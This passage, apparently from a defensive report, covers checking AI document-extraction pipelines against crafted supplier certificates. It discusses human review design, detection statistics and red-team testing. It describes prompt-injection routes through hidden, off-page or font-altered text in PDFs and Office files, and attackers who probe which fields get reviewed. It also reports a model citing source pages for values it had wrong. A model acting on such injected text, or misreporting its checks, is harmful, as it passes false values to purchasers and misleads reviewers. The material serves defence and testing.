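The paper gives the total as two of 39, so it must count some groups of swapped cells as single errors. The model described the other entries as correct, and it cited supposed source pages for swapped cells and for two of the random sentences. A page number from a model is therefore poor evidence that the value is on that page, or that the model checked the value against the page.

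The researchers had found no significant errors in the original spreadsheet, but the model still proposed 15 corrections to the citations and 38 additional excerpts, of which the researchers considered 12 potentially useful. Most of the rest repeated what the spreadsheet already contained, and four excerpts did not come from the document in question.

The test probably understates what a current model can do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is two years old, and it received five documents at once, with a long list of fields and a single prompt. The newer model in *Counting the Bandages* needed lookups to find errors, which suggests the software should make the checking model look up each value separately instead of relying on a general request to be careful.

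A lookup in the extractor's text would still confirm 21 kN. But if the checking model were given an image of the outlined area and asked only what number it shows, it could well answer 12. A program would then compare that answer with the record, so the model's prompt would never need to include the recorded value.

### Dividing the work between reviewers

People can check values in the same way. In *blind entry*, the reviewer finds the value in the document and types it before seeing the model's answer, and a program reports any difference. This avoids anchoring and addresses two problems that highlighting does not. A reviewer who finds a temperature limit in the footer will type it, and the program will report that it conflicts with the model's "not stated". A reviewer who has to search for the load may also find both the table and the retest remark.

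Blind entry takes longer, and someone has to check the page again to settle each difference. Some differences will be the reviewer's own mistakes, as the errors of the human-only method in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues suggest.

In independent double extraction, the traditional standard for systematic reviews, two people work blind and a third settles their disagreements. Its main advantage over pairing one blind reviewer with a model is that it does not depend on the model. It also helps with printed false claims, because one person may take the load from the table and the other from the remark, and the third person then sees both values. EviStreams gives up some of this independence for speed by showing both reviewers the model's value.

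Reviewers do the least work when they check only the values that matter most. *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a set of guidelines for systematic reviews that use AI, divides fields into three classes. A model may fill in descriptive fields, such as a study's country, if a person quickly verifies them. It may suggest values for interpretive fields, such as themes, but people must do the coding and resolve differences. If a quantity affects the conclusions, a person must confirm it against the source, line by line or on the page. The advice draws on published studies of extraction and on consultations with 21 specialists, but not on a trial of the three classes.

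The time each arrangement takes depends on the document. The next table uses an invented certificate with 20 fields, six of them quantities. The assumptions are that confirming an outlined value takes 10 seconds, finding and typing one takes 30 seconds, settling a disagreement takes two minutes, and one entry in 20 leads to a disagreement where there are two entries to compare.

| Arrangement | Staff minutes per certificate |
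|---|---:|
| One person confirms the six quantities on the page | 1.0 |
| One person enters the six quantities blind | 3.6 |
| Two people check all 20 pre-filled values, a third settles disagreements | 8.7 |
| One person enters all 20 values blind | 12.0 |
| Two people enter all 20 values blind, a third settles disagreements | 22.0 |

At 1,000 certificates a month, the first arrangement would take about 17 hours and the last about 367. The real gap may be smaller, since confirming a value properly can take longer than 10 seconds, and time gained by skipping the reading is not a real saving. The Gartlehner trial measured a saving of 41 minutes per study, but for research papers rather than certificates.

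Checking only the quantities can miss errors in other fields. All 19 errors in the audit by Nong and colleagues were in a field with a few fixed categories, which would probably count as descriptive under ARISMA. A rule that required confirmation of numbers alone would have missed every one. On the certificate, a supplier who knew that clerks confirmed only numbers could change "fail" to "pass", or alter the grade of steel. An owner should therefore choose which fields to confirm based on the harm a wrong value could cause, and treat a yes/no finding that releases a shipment as seriously as the load figure.

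Entering the bracket's load, test result and steel grade blind would take about a minute and a half, plus time to settle any differences. The remaining fields could go through the quicker check on the page. The record should keep the model's value, the reviewer's entry, the final decision and the span for each, as EviStreams does. If a bracket later breaks at 12 kN, the manufacturer can then find out whether the extractor, the model or the clerk introduced the 21, and which other certificates from that supplier need rechecking.

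## How much review can catch when crafted documents are rare

Comparing extracted values with the page can catch errors only in the documents that somebody checks. A company that receives thousands of certificates a month may review a small sample, or only the ones an automatic check has flagged. Nearly all the documents its reviewers see will contain no injected instructions.

### The chance of catching one wrong value

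Five things have to happen before a reviewer catches a distorted value. Let

- *s* be the chance that the company selects the document for review,
- *o* the chance that the reviewer opens the source at the relevant place,
- *v* the chance that the source shows the discrepancy,
- *n* the chance that the reviewer notices it, and
- *r* the chance that the reviewer reports it.

If each probability counts only the cases that got through the earlier steps, then

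*P*(caught) = *s* × *o* × *v* × *n* × *r*

No factor can exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed the smallest factor. If the company selects 5% of documents and the other four factors are 90% each, the chance of catching a given wrong value is 3.3%. Perfect reviewers would raise it only to 5%, while selecting twice as many documents would raise it to 6.6%. If the false value is printed on the page, *v* is zero, so the product is also zero however many certificates the company reviews.

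The last factor is easy to forget. A clerk who changes 21 kN to 12 kN and moves on has corrected one record, but the company won't know to recheck the supplier's other certificates.

### Exposing a campaign and correcting its values

Suppose a manufacturer receives 2,000 certificates, 10 of them crafted, and reviews a random 5%, or 100 certificates. The chance that the sample contains at least one crafted certificate is

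1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Now suppose reviewers notice and report half of the wrong values they see. Each crafted certificate then has a 2.5% chance of being the one that gives the supplier away, and the chance of catching any of them is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

The catch rate of one half is an assumption, though not an absurd one. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rejected 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The doctors who checked draft replies to patients caught about a third of the errors in them. A clerk comparing two printed numbers should catch more, but has to open the certificate to do so.

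If the manufacturer reviews all 2,000 certificates at the same level of skill, the chance of missing all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000, so it will almost surely discover that somebody is cheating. But an average of five of the ten wrong values will remain in its records after that review.

Exposing a campaign and correcting its values are therefore separate goals. Catching one crafted certificate is enough to expose the campaign, and the manufacturer can then recheck everything that supplier has sent. Reviewing about 52% of the certificates would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. But if any weak bracket could injure someone, every value has to be right, and the 5% sample corrects an average of only 0.25 of the ten wrong values.

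### When most flags are false

The manufacturer could instead review only the documents that an automatic check flags. Assume the check flags every crafted document and 2.6% of harmless ones, the false alarm rate Li measured for Prism on ordinary Office files. If one document in 1,000 is crafted, then 1,000 documents produce one real flag and about 26 false ones, so about one flag in 27 is real. In general,

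share of flags that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of documents that are crafted, *d* is the check's detection rate and *f* is its false alarm rate. Here *d* is already 100%, so the only way to improve the check is to lower *f*. Halving *f* to 1.3% would make about one flag in 14 real.

The answer depends heavily on *p*, which the manufacturer doesn't know. With ten crafted certificates in 2,000, the same check would produce ten real flags and about 52 false ones, so about one flag in six would be real. Either queue has a far higher share of crafted documents than the incoming mail. But a clerk who dismisses 26 flags for every real one has good reason to expect the next flag to be harmless too.

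### What rarity does to attention

Psychologists have studied this problem mainly by having people search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the classic experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%.

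People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from other things, or because they demand more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Sensitivity* is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The *criterion* is the amount of evidence a person requires before reporting a target. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct values has the same sensitivity as one who catches 70% and wrongly flags 2%. The second reviewer just has a stricter criterion.

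Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one (a stricter criterion), but there was no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity). Professional radiologists and baggage screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

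Most of the rare-target conditions in those studies had a target in 2% to 5% of images. The evidence therefore applies fairly well to a queue in which one flag in 27 is real, a rate of 3.7%. It applies poorly to unflagged certificates, because few studies tested rates below 1%. The average effect may also be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects and Caruso's group could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their conditions.

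It is also unclear whether any of this applies to certificates. A clerk who has read both 12 and 21 needs no further evidence that they differ, so a stricter criterion should matter less than it does for a blurred shape in an X-ray. But rarity also affects how long people look. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects in each image and answer "absent" sooner. For a clerk, the equivalent would be approving the record without opening the certificate, which lowers *o* rather than *n*.

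Feedback can make the effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because nearly every message confirmed that nothing was there. A review screen that marks each dismissed flag "confirmed harmless" might do the same. Most reviewers get no such feedback, so the effect may be smaller for them than in the laboratory. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and count more things as targets. A clerk who did this would report harmless differences in formatting.

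### Misses that reviewers share

Exposure under full review is nearly certain if each crafted certificate gives the manufacturer an independent 50% chance of catching the trick. That assumption is probably false, because a supplier who has found a trick that works will likely use it on all ten certificates. If half of the clerks always notice the trick, the other half never do, and one clerk handles all ten certificates, the chance of exposure falls from 99.9% to 50%.

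Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, devised a way to measure how far misses repeat. They asked people to find a letter T among Ls and showed them every display twice. Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the shares of targets missed on the first and second showing, and *P*₁₂ the share missed both times. If misses are random, *P*₁₂ equals *P*₁ × *P*₂. If it is higher, the share of targets that the person would never find is

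*d* = (*P*₁₂ − *P*₁*P*₂) / (1 − *P*₁ − *P*₂ + *P*₁₂)

(This *d* is unrelated to the detection rate above.) Misses were almost entirely random when the letters were clear and the background was plain, but people repeatedly missed some of the faint letters when contrast varied and the background was noisy.

The formula can be extended to two clerks, although the experiment tested one person looking twice. If each clerk misses 30% of wrong values and both miss 20%, then *d* is about 18%. Adding a third clerk with the same habits would only reduce the share that everybody misses from 20% to 18.6%. If the clerks' misses were independent, two clerks would both miss 9% of wrong values, and three would all miss 2.7%. Second and third clerks should therefore help most with clearly printed numbers, and least with a limit in faint type that nobody thinks to look for.

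Studies of double reading have had mixed results. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite earlier work in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite one study in which double reading helped with rare targets and one in which it did not.

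AI reviewers also miss some of the same errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. People may be less prone to this, since *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that the doctors who checked draft replies caught omissions about as often as other errors. If that holds for certificates, pairing a model with a person would catch more missing limits than pairing it with another model. This evidence is weak, however, because the tasks were different and the doctors missed most errors of both kinds.

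### Attackers who learn the routine

A supplier with regular orders can find out what a customer checks. It can send a certificate with a small discrepancy in one field and call it a typing mistake if anyone complains. If nobody does, the supplier has some evidence that the customer doesn't check that field.

Suppliers can easily learn fixed review rules. If reviewers always confirm the load but never the grade of steel, *s* is zero for the grade, and so is the chance that review catches a change to it. A supplier can't learn to avoid a random sample, but a small sample is a weak deterrent. At a 2.5% chance of detection per certificate, a supplier who alters one certificate a week has about an even chance of remaining undetected after 27 weeks.

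The attacker also chooses the size of the error. A supplier who has to reach 20 kN has no reason to claim 40. Smaller errors were harder to catch in *EduPanel*, where experts caught 55% of planted ratings that were wrong by four points but only 29% of those wrong by two.

### Selecting by stakes and by who gains

A company can catch far more crafted documents with the same number of reviews if it guesses well where they are. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 certificates are for load-bearing parts, and eight of the ten crafted ones are among them. The table compares four ways of choosing certificates to review, again assuming that reviewers catch half of the wrong values they see and that their misses are independent.

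| Certificates reviewed | Number | Chance of exposing the campaign | Wrong values caught, on average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random 5% | 100 | 22% | 0.25 |
| Half of the load-bearing group | 100 | 90% | 2 |
| All flagged files, if the check misses nothing | 62 | 99.9% | 5 |
| All | 2,000 | 99.9% | 5 |

The third row's apparently unbeatable result depends on a perfect detector. If the supplier uses a trick the detector does not cover, reviewers will see none of the supplier's certificates. The second row's method also fails if the supplier moves to parts outside the group.

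Keeping some random reviews helps only a little. If the manufacturer spends 80 reviews on the load-bearing group and 20 on everything else, instead of all 100 on the group, the chance of exposing a crafted certificate rises from zero to about 5% when all ten are outside the group. When all ten are inside it, the chance falls from 90% to about 83%.

There appears to be little direct evidence on how to select documents for review when an attacker is trying to avoid selection. The closest is *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of food-assistance payments in the United States. When the AI caught 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions could reach a target if staff reviewed only the cases it flagged, and 25 could if staff also carried out ordinary reviews. With perfect detection, the numbers were 21 and 27. Adding ordinary reviews therefore made the result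 less dependent on how well the AI detected errors. However, the researchers chose fixed probabilities for the simulation, and an attacker would try to change them.

A good selection rule considers both the stakes and who would gain if the value were wrong. Suppliers complain about errors that lose them a sale but not about errors that win them one, so the manufacturer can leave most rejections for suppliers to challenge and review the values that let a part pass, particularly where the part would have failed without them. This also works for documents such as CVs, where an employer would check the qualifications that got an applicant shortlisted. It works badly when the attacker wants a rejection, for instance when a competitor has tampered with somebody else's file.

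### Planted errors as routine quality control

Real threats are rare in passengers' bags, so airports add false ones. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat, and the system immediately shows whether the software had inserted it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports typically add these threats to the images of 1% to 4% of bags.

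An extraction pipeline could also plant errors without altering any document. The software would occasionally show the clerk 21 kN where the pipeline had correctly extracted 12. A clerk who opened the certificate would see the mismatch. The software would have to restore the true value before passing the record on, much as screeners inspect a bag again without the planted image. If the manufacturer planted errors in 3% of its 2,000 records, about one record in 30 would contain a deliberate error, instead of one in 200.

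Becker and colleagues tested whether planting targets improves detection of real ones. Participants looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and the researchers mixed in extra displays that always had a target. When every planted target was the same letter, people became better at finding that letter in the ordinary displays, but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment suggested that this happened because people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen planted most often.

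So a company that plants only swapped digits will probably not teach its reviewers to look for a missing temperature limit. It would have to plant every kind of error it fears, including deleted limits, reversed yes/no findings and numbers from the wrong row. However, letters are a very artificial test, and Becker's group leave open whether people would generalise better within a meaningful category such as weapons.

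Planting targets may make people more suspicious without making them better at detection. Chen and Howe compared planting with double screening in a laboratory version of breast screening. For double screening, observers worked in pairs on every image. For planting, one observer saw each image, and the time saved was used for planted targets. With simulated tumours, planting raised both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, with no convincing gain in sensitivity, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which, of seven remedies, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Becker's group saw no such increase, but false alarms were so rare in their tasks that a small change would have been hard to detect.

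A company might gladly accept the trade-off that Chen and Howe rejected, because a false alarm about a certificate only requires someone to spend a couple of minutes looking at the page, whereas one in breast screening can lead to a frightening and invasive examination.

Planted errors also give each reviewer a score. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners' scores predicted their results in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that planted errors measure the ability to detect real ones, at least in baggage screening.

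A usable score needs many trials. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation between scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. If a test becomes *k* times as long, its reliability rises from *r*₁ to

*r*₂ = *kr*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁)

Reaching 0.8, the minimum Buser's group recommend when a score has consequences for the person being scored, would take about 170 images. A clerk who reviews 1,000 records a month, with errors planted in 3% of them, would need nearly six months to see that many errors. The numbers may differ for clerks. They also assume that the errors are hard enough to catch, because the score can't separate careful reviewers from careless ones if almost everyone catches almost every error.

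The planted errors must also look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% looked artificial or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to spot signs that an image was planted instead of learning to spot threats. Similarly, a company that plants loads of 900 kN would train its clerks to look for absurd numbers, which a sensible supplier would not use in a crafted document.

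Because the company knows which errors it planted, it can also reward reviewers for finding them. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when all targets earned the same. Prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward.

### Workload and rotation

European rules require baggage screeners to stop or change tasks after 20 minutes. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) let 22 screeners continue for up to an hour. The share of planted images they caught stayed stable at low and average workloads but fell over time at high workloads, because the screeners worked faster. An earlier simulation, *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, found that performance did not decline over an hour and that breaks reduced distress but not errors.

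Pace seems to matter more than the length of a shift. Buser's group cite a study in which screeners who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of planted images at first, but 87% after half an hour. A clerk who spends ten seconds on each value checks six a minute, which is slightly faster. The tasks are too different for the threshold to carry over, but a manager who sets that pace as a quota can't assume that the last hundred values get as much attention as the first.

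Spreading a supplier's documents among clerks who miss different things is a better reason for rotation than tiredness. Suppose again that half of the clerks always notice a trick and half never do. If one clerk reviews all ten crafted certificates, the chance of catching at least one is 50%, but it rises to 99.9% if the manufacturer assigns each certificate at random among a large group of clerks. The clerks catch five wrong values on average in both cases, so rotation makes discovering the supplier much more likely but doesn't correct any more records on the first pass.

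## How to test an extraction pipeline together with its reviewers

The estimates for the manufacturer's 2,000 certificates were based on a guess that reviewers catch half of the wrong values they see. A company could replace that guess with its own measurement, made in two stages. It first tests the software to find out which crafted documents produce wrong values, then gives those values to reviewers who work under different conditions. The stages are kept separate because a faulty extractor and a hurried review need different fixes.

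Published tests of crafted documents cover much of stage one and none of stage two.

| Test | Comparison without the attack | What counted as a success | Reviewers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | 150 runs, not checked for correct answers | Telltale text in the output | None |
| Liu and Ming | 1,260 runs with the gap removed | Attacker's claim reported as fact | None |
| Li | A clean version of each document | Attacker's version without a warning | None |
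| Liu and colleagues (*LongPIBench*) | Every task without an injection | Attacker's goal reached | None |
| Thienpreecha and Subramanian | Harmless variants matched to the attacks | Detector's verdict on the file | None |

The medical trials randomised real physicians, but the researchers wrote the wrong advice themselves, so the trials cannot show which errors a crafted document would produce.

### Stage one: what reaches the model

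The tester begins with marker files like Li's, which have a unique string in each place that can hold text, and searches the extractor's output for those strings. Li also extracted the raw text of every part of each file. If a string appeared there but not in the extractor's output, the extractor had dropped or altered it.

Reading the extractor's source code is not enough. Li found that one PowerPoint library could read 179 kinds of element, but extractors built on such libraries often pass on only some of what the libraries read.

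A company that buys a finished product may never see the extracted text, but it can ask the product to repeat short codes from test pages. Liu and Ming needed only four pages to tell apart all 16 PDF programs in their study, because each program returned a different combination of strings. With an unknown product, the answers reveal a type of behaviour rather than an exact program, since the vendor may clean the text after extraction. They can still be better evidence than the product's own log. For example, Kimi's web chat displayed a log naming the extractor PyPDF2, but its answer did not match that program's behaviour.

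Markers show whether text arrives, but not whether it has changed. To check for changes, the tester should also use files with known digits, number formats and table layouts, and compare the extracted text with the page.

### Pairs of crafted and clean documents

The tester next makes pairs of realistic documents, each with a crafted document and a matched control that has the same visible content but stores it in a form the extractor reads correctly. For the pump manual, Li's control had the pressure limit in the body instead of the footer. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a study of model-written peer reviews, keeps the papers, models and prompts the same and adds only the injected instruction, so the instruction is the likely cause of any consistent difference.

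A test file can also be faulty, and a tester who doesn't check it could mistake the fault for a successful defence. Before using a pair of PDFs, Thienpreecha and Subramanian confirmed that the injected text was in the crafted file and not in the clean one, and they used OCR to check that it was hidden on the rendered page.

Tests need a no-attack control because the model sometimes gives the attacker's preferred answer without being attacked. In *LongPIBench*, GPT-4o approved 27% of code changes both with no attack and with the plainest kind of injected instruction. Reporting only the second figure would imply a 27% success rate for an instruction that apparently had no effect.

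The tester should also rerun the controls whenever the pipeline changes, because a protection can alter the results for clean documents. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the refund dispute, found that the model Kimi K2.5 completed 87.8% of clean cases without spotlighting, which marks outside text throughout, and 98.9% with it. A protection can also make results worse. In *LongPIBench*, Llama 3.1 8B gave 3% of clean papers the top ratings an attacker would want, while its specially trained version, Meta SecAlign 8B, gave them to 15%.

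Researchers often reduce random variation to make their results repeatable. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, for example, sets each model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero. A company should test with the settings of its live pipeline, since it wants to know how often that pipeline fails.

### Scoring each field

Suppose again that the certificate shows 12 kN and the attacker wants 21. The tester gives the load field one of three scores.

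| Load field | Score |
|---|---|
| 12 kN | Correct |
| 21 kN | Attacker's value |
| 18 kN, or blank | Other error |

The tester has to define the attacker's value before the run. If the attack is meant to suppress a failed test, the attacker's value is a blank or a missing row, and a tester who looked only for false numbers would miss it.

Warnings need a separate column because an answer can include one whichever of the three scores it gets. Claude's answer about the false $0.01 price, for example, would score as correct with a warning. A warning should count only if it is specific.

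Mutually exclusive scores also prevent a run from counting as both a completed task and a successful attack. In the refund experiments, DeepSeek V3.1 completed 94.4% of tasks without an attack and 79.5% under attack, while 23.2% of attacks succeeded. The last two figures add up to 102.7%, so if they cover the same runs, at least 2.7% of runs counted as both.

A program can compare numbers exactly, but free text requires judgement, and the method of judging affects the result. In the agent experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the average success rate was 19.6% when a language model did the scoring and 15.4% under fixed rules. Li used a language model to score chat assistants and rules to score coding agents, which is another reason not to compare the two groups closely. Liu and Ming scored summaries by keyword, then read every apparent success themselves to exclude warnings. For a pipeline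 that writes summaries, a person should likewise read at least a sample of the apparent successes, along with some apparent failures.

### Why one success rate misleads

Accuracy averaged over all fields can hide a successful attack. Suppose a bracket's certificate has 20 fields and an attack changes only the load. If the pipeline records the wrong load in 90 of 100 runs and gets every other field right, its average accuracy is still 95.5% (1,910 of 2,000 fields).

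Averaging over attacks can also understate the risk. If a company tries five attacks and only one works, but works every time, the overall success rate is 20%. A supplier who discovers which one works will use only that attack and succeed 100% of the time. Averaging over tasks has the same problem. The 19.6% average in the agent experiments included a technical-writing task at 51.6%.

Testers should report a separate rate for each combination of field, attack and route into the pipeline. The highest rates in fields where an error could cause harm matter more than the overall average.

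### How many runs are enough

Small numbers of runs leave wide margins. If an attack succeeds in a share *p* of *n* runs, the usual 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. When every run succeeds, the lower limit simplifies to *n* / (*n* + *z*²). For ten successes in ten runs, that is 10 / 13.84, or 72%.

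| Successful attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---:|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 0 of 73 | 0% to 5% |

The first row matters most to a defender because an attack that fails ten times in a row could still work more than one time in four. Lowering the upper limit on its success rate to 1% would take about 380 consecutive failures.

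These intervals assume independent runs and apply only to the document tested. Ten runs of one certificate provide little evidence about other certificates. Li's attacks on chat assistants mostly succeeded in either all ten runs or none. When outcomes are that consistent, repeating the same file adds little information. For the same 100 runs, a company would usually learn more from running 50 different certificates twice each than from running ten certificates ten times each.

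### Stage two: randomising the reviewers

Stage two uses saved outputs from stage one so that every reviewer judges the same values. A computer randomly assigns reviewers to four working conditions. If reviewers chose their own conditions, the most careful people might all pick the most careful method, and the company could not tell whether the method or the people made the difference.

| Condition | What the reviewer sees for the altered certificate |
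|---|---|
| Value only | 21 kN |
| Value with source span | 21 kN and the extractor's line "Failure load: 21 kN" |
| Value with rendered page | 21 kN and an image of the page, which shows 12 kN |
| Independent entry | The image of the page and an empty field |

The source span here is text from the extractor, so it repeats the false value. A test would show whether the span also makes reviewers more confident in that value. The difference between the last two conditions would show how much the pre-filled number influences reviewers who have the page in front of them.

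Every reviewer should receive four kinds of record, in mixed order.

| Record | Page | Pipeline's value | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12 kN | 12 kN | Approve |
| Ordinary error | 12 kN, with 18 kN in the next row | 18 kN | Correct to 12 |
| Hidden distortion | 12 kN | 21 kN | Correct to 12 |
| Visible false claim | 12 kN and a remark about a retest at 21 kN | 21 kN | Ask the laboratory |

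Reviewers need a button for "ask the laboratory", and some of the clean records should report a genuine retest. Without those records, a reviewer who queried every mention of a retest would get a perfect score, and the test would not measure how many honest suppliers that habit would delay.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test files instead of the errors, as one detector did in *CrackedPDFs*. This could happen if every distorted certificate came from an unfamiliar supplier. To prevent this, the company can make a clean and a distorted version of each certificate and give them to different reviewers, so that nobody sees both.

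### What to measure

The four main measures are the detection rate, the false alarm rate, the number of wrong values left after review, and the time per record. Suppose a reviewer checks 40 records, ten of them wrong. The reviewer corrects eight of the ten, flags three of the 30 correct values, and changes one of those three to a wrong number. The detection rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is 10%. Three wrong values remain, two that the reviewer missed and one the reviewer introduced.

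The company needs all four measures because each is easy to improve by making another worse. A reviewer can detect every error by flagging everything, or work very fast by approving everything. Independent entry might detect the most distortions but introduce enough typing mistakes to cancel part of the gain, which only the count of remaining errors would show.

The company should report the rates separately for hidden distortions, ordinary errors and visible claims. The software should also log whether the reviewer opened the page and displayed the relevant line. A reviewer who never looked needs a different screen or more time, while one who looked and still approved the value 21 may have needed a row label or a column heading.

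### How many reviewers are enough

Suppose the company wants to know whether showing the rendered page raises detection of hidden distortions from 60% to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference that does not exist, and wants an 80% chance (the *power*) of finding the difference if it does. With detection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their average *p̄*, the number of judgements each group needs is

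*n* = (1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With 0.6, 0.8 and an average of 0.7, this gives about 82. Each judgement is one reviewer's decision about one hidden distortion, so clean records do not count towards this number.

The formula assumes that the 82 judgements are independent, but one careful clerk may catch nearly everything and another almost nothing. If each reviewer makes *m* judgements and the correlation between judgements by the same person is *ρ*, the company has to multiply *n* by

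1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

If each reviewer makes ten judgements and the correlation is 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. Each group then needs about 230 judgements instead of 82, which means 23 reviewers per group and 92 across all four conditions.

Giving each reviewer more work barely reduces the number of reviewers needed. With 20 judgements each, the company would still need 20 reviewers per group, and no amount of extra work could bring that below 17. The correlation matters more, since at 0.4 each group would need 38 reviewers, and the company can only guess its value until it runs a pilot.

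These numbers are for one planned comparison. Four groups allow six comparisons, and testing all six raises the chance of a false finding. Dividing the 5% risk equally among them would raise the requirement to about 36 reviewers per group, or 144 in total. Few companies can spare that many clerks, so most should choose the main comparison in advance and perhaps test only two conditions.

The calculation also ignores differences between documents. If all 230 judgements concern the same ten certificates and one has very faint type, almost everyone may miss that one. The company should use many certificates and an analysis that allows for differences between documents as well as between people.

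### Reviewers who expect an attack

A clerk who knows that the study is about crafted documents will probably compare every number with the page. The measured detection rate may therefore be far higher than the rate during routine work.

The company could describe the exercise as a comparison of review screens, which is true but incomplete. Reviewers should agree beforehand that some details will stay secret until the end. After everyone has finished, the company should explain the full purpose and let reviewers withdraw their results. If it explains sooner, the first reviewers to finish will tell the rest. Managers should not receive individual scores, because staff who fear for their jobs would check unusually carefully and their participation would hardly be voluntary.

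With enough reviewers, a company could measure the effect of expecting an attack by warning a random half of each group. If the warned reviewers did much better, an on-screen reminder might be worth testing, though its effect could fade with time.

The frequency of errors creates a similar problem, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. If one record in 27 had a hidden distortion, like the flagged files in the earlier example, a reviewer would need 270 records to see ten of them. At 30 seconds per record, that takes two and a quarter hours. At one in 1,000, it takes 10,000 records and about 83 hours. A test at realistic rates is practical for a queue of flagged files but hardly for unflagged mail. There, the company could run the same test at two higher rates and see whether detection falls as errors become rarer. It could then gather further evidence over several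 months by routinely planting errors.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

Once the company has adjusted its pipeline until every attack in a fixed set of test files fails, a good result on that set is weak evidence that the pipeline will resist an attack from the next supplier. The company should therefore hold back some types of attack until it has finished changing the pipeline. It should also give a separate team a copy of the pipeline, a description of its protections and a fixed amount of time to defeat them. The result should include the number of attempts and the hours spent, because a month without a successful attack is much stronger evidence than two hours without one.

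Adaptive tests are hard to compare between systems because a system can look safer if the attacker practised on a different one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests by the security company Gray Swan, whose automated attacker, Shade, wrote injections for 85 recorded sessions of AI agents. Shade had trained against Claude models, so the report advises caution in comparing models. A company choosing between two pipelines should have its testers spend equal time attacking each.

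The team should also test attacks designed to fool the reviewers. If reviewers who see the rendered page catch nearly every swapped digit, a sensible attacker will switch to a printed remark about a retest. The detection rate for swapped digits will then no longer matter much.

### Test files in live systems

If a crafted certificate gets out of the test environment, it could put a false load figure into the real purchasing system. Li points out that a document can also affect other people's answers if an organisation adds it to a collection that a model searches. The test should run in a separate account with no connection to purchasing or to shared document collections, and the certificates should name invented suppliers and parts. A visible "TEST" label would reveal the test to reviewers, so the company can instead keep a list of the files' digital fingerprints and search its live systems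 for them afterwards.

Test results also go out of date. In Liu and Ming's tests, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 were each exposed to 21 of 25 PDF gaps, but GPT-5.5 was exposed to only 18. The three that disappeared involved tiny, flattened or off-page text, while attacks using altered font tables still worked. Li warns that vendors can change, without notice, how their products read files. Testers should therefore record the date, the model version, how the file was supplied and the document's length with every result.

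Repeating the whole test each month would cost the company too much, but it can run marker files every day. If the returned strings change, the company should repeat stage one. It needs new reviewers only if the new software lets through kinds of error that the previous reviewers never saw.
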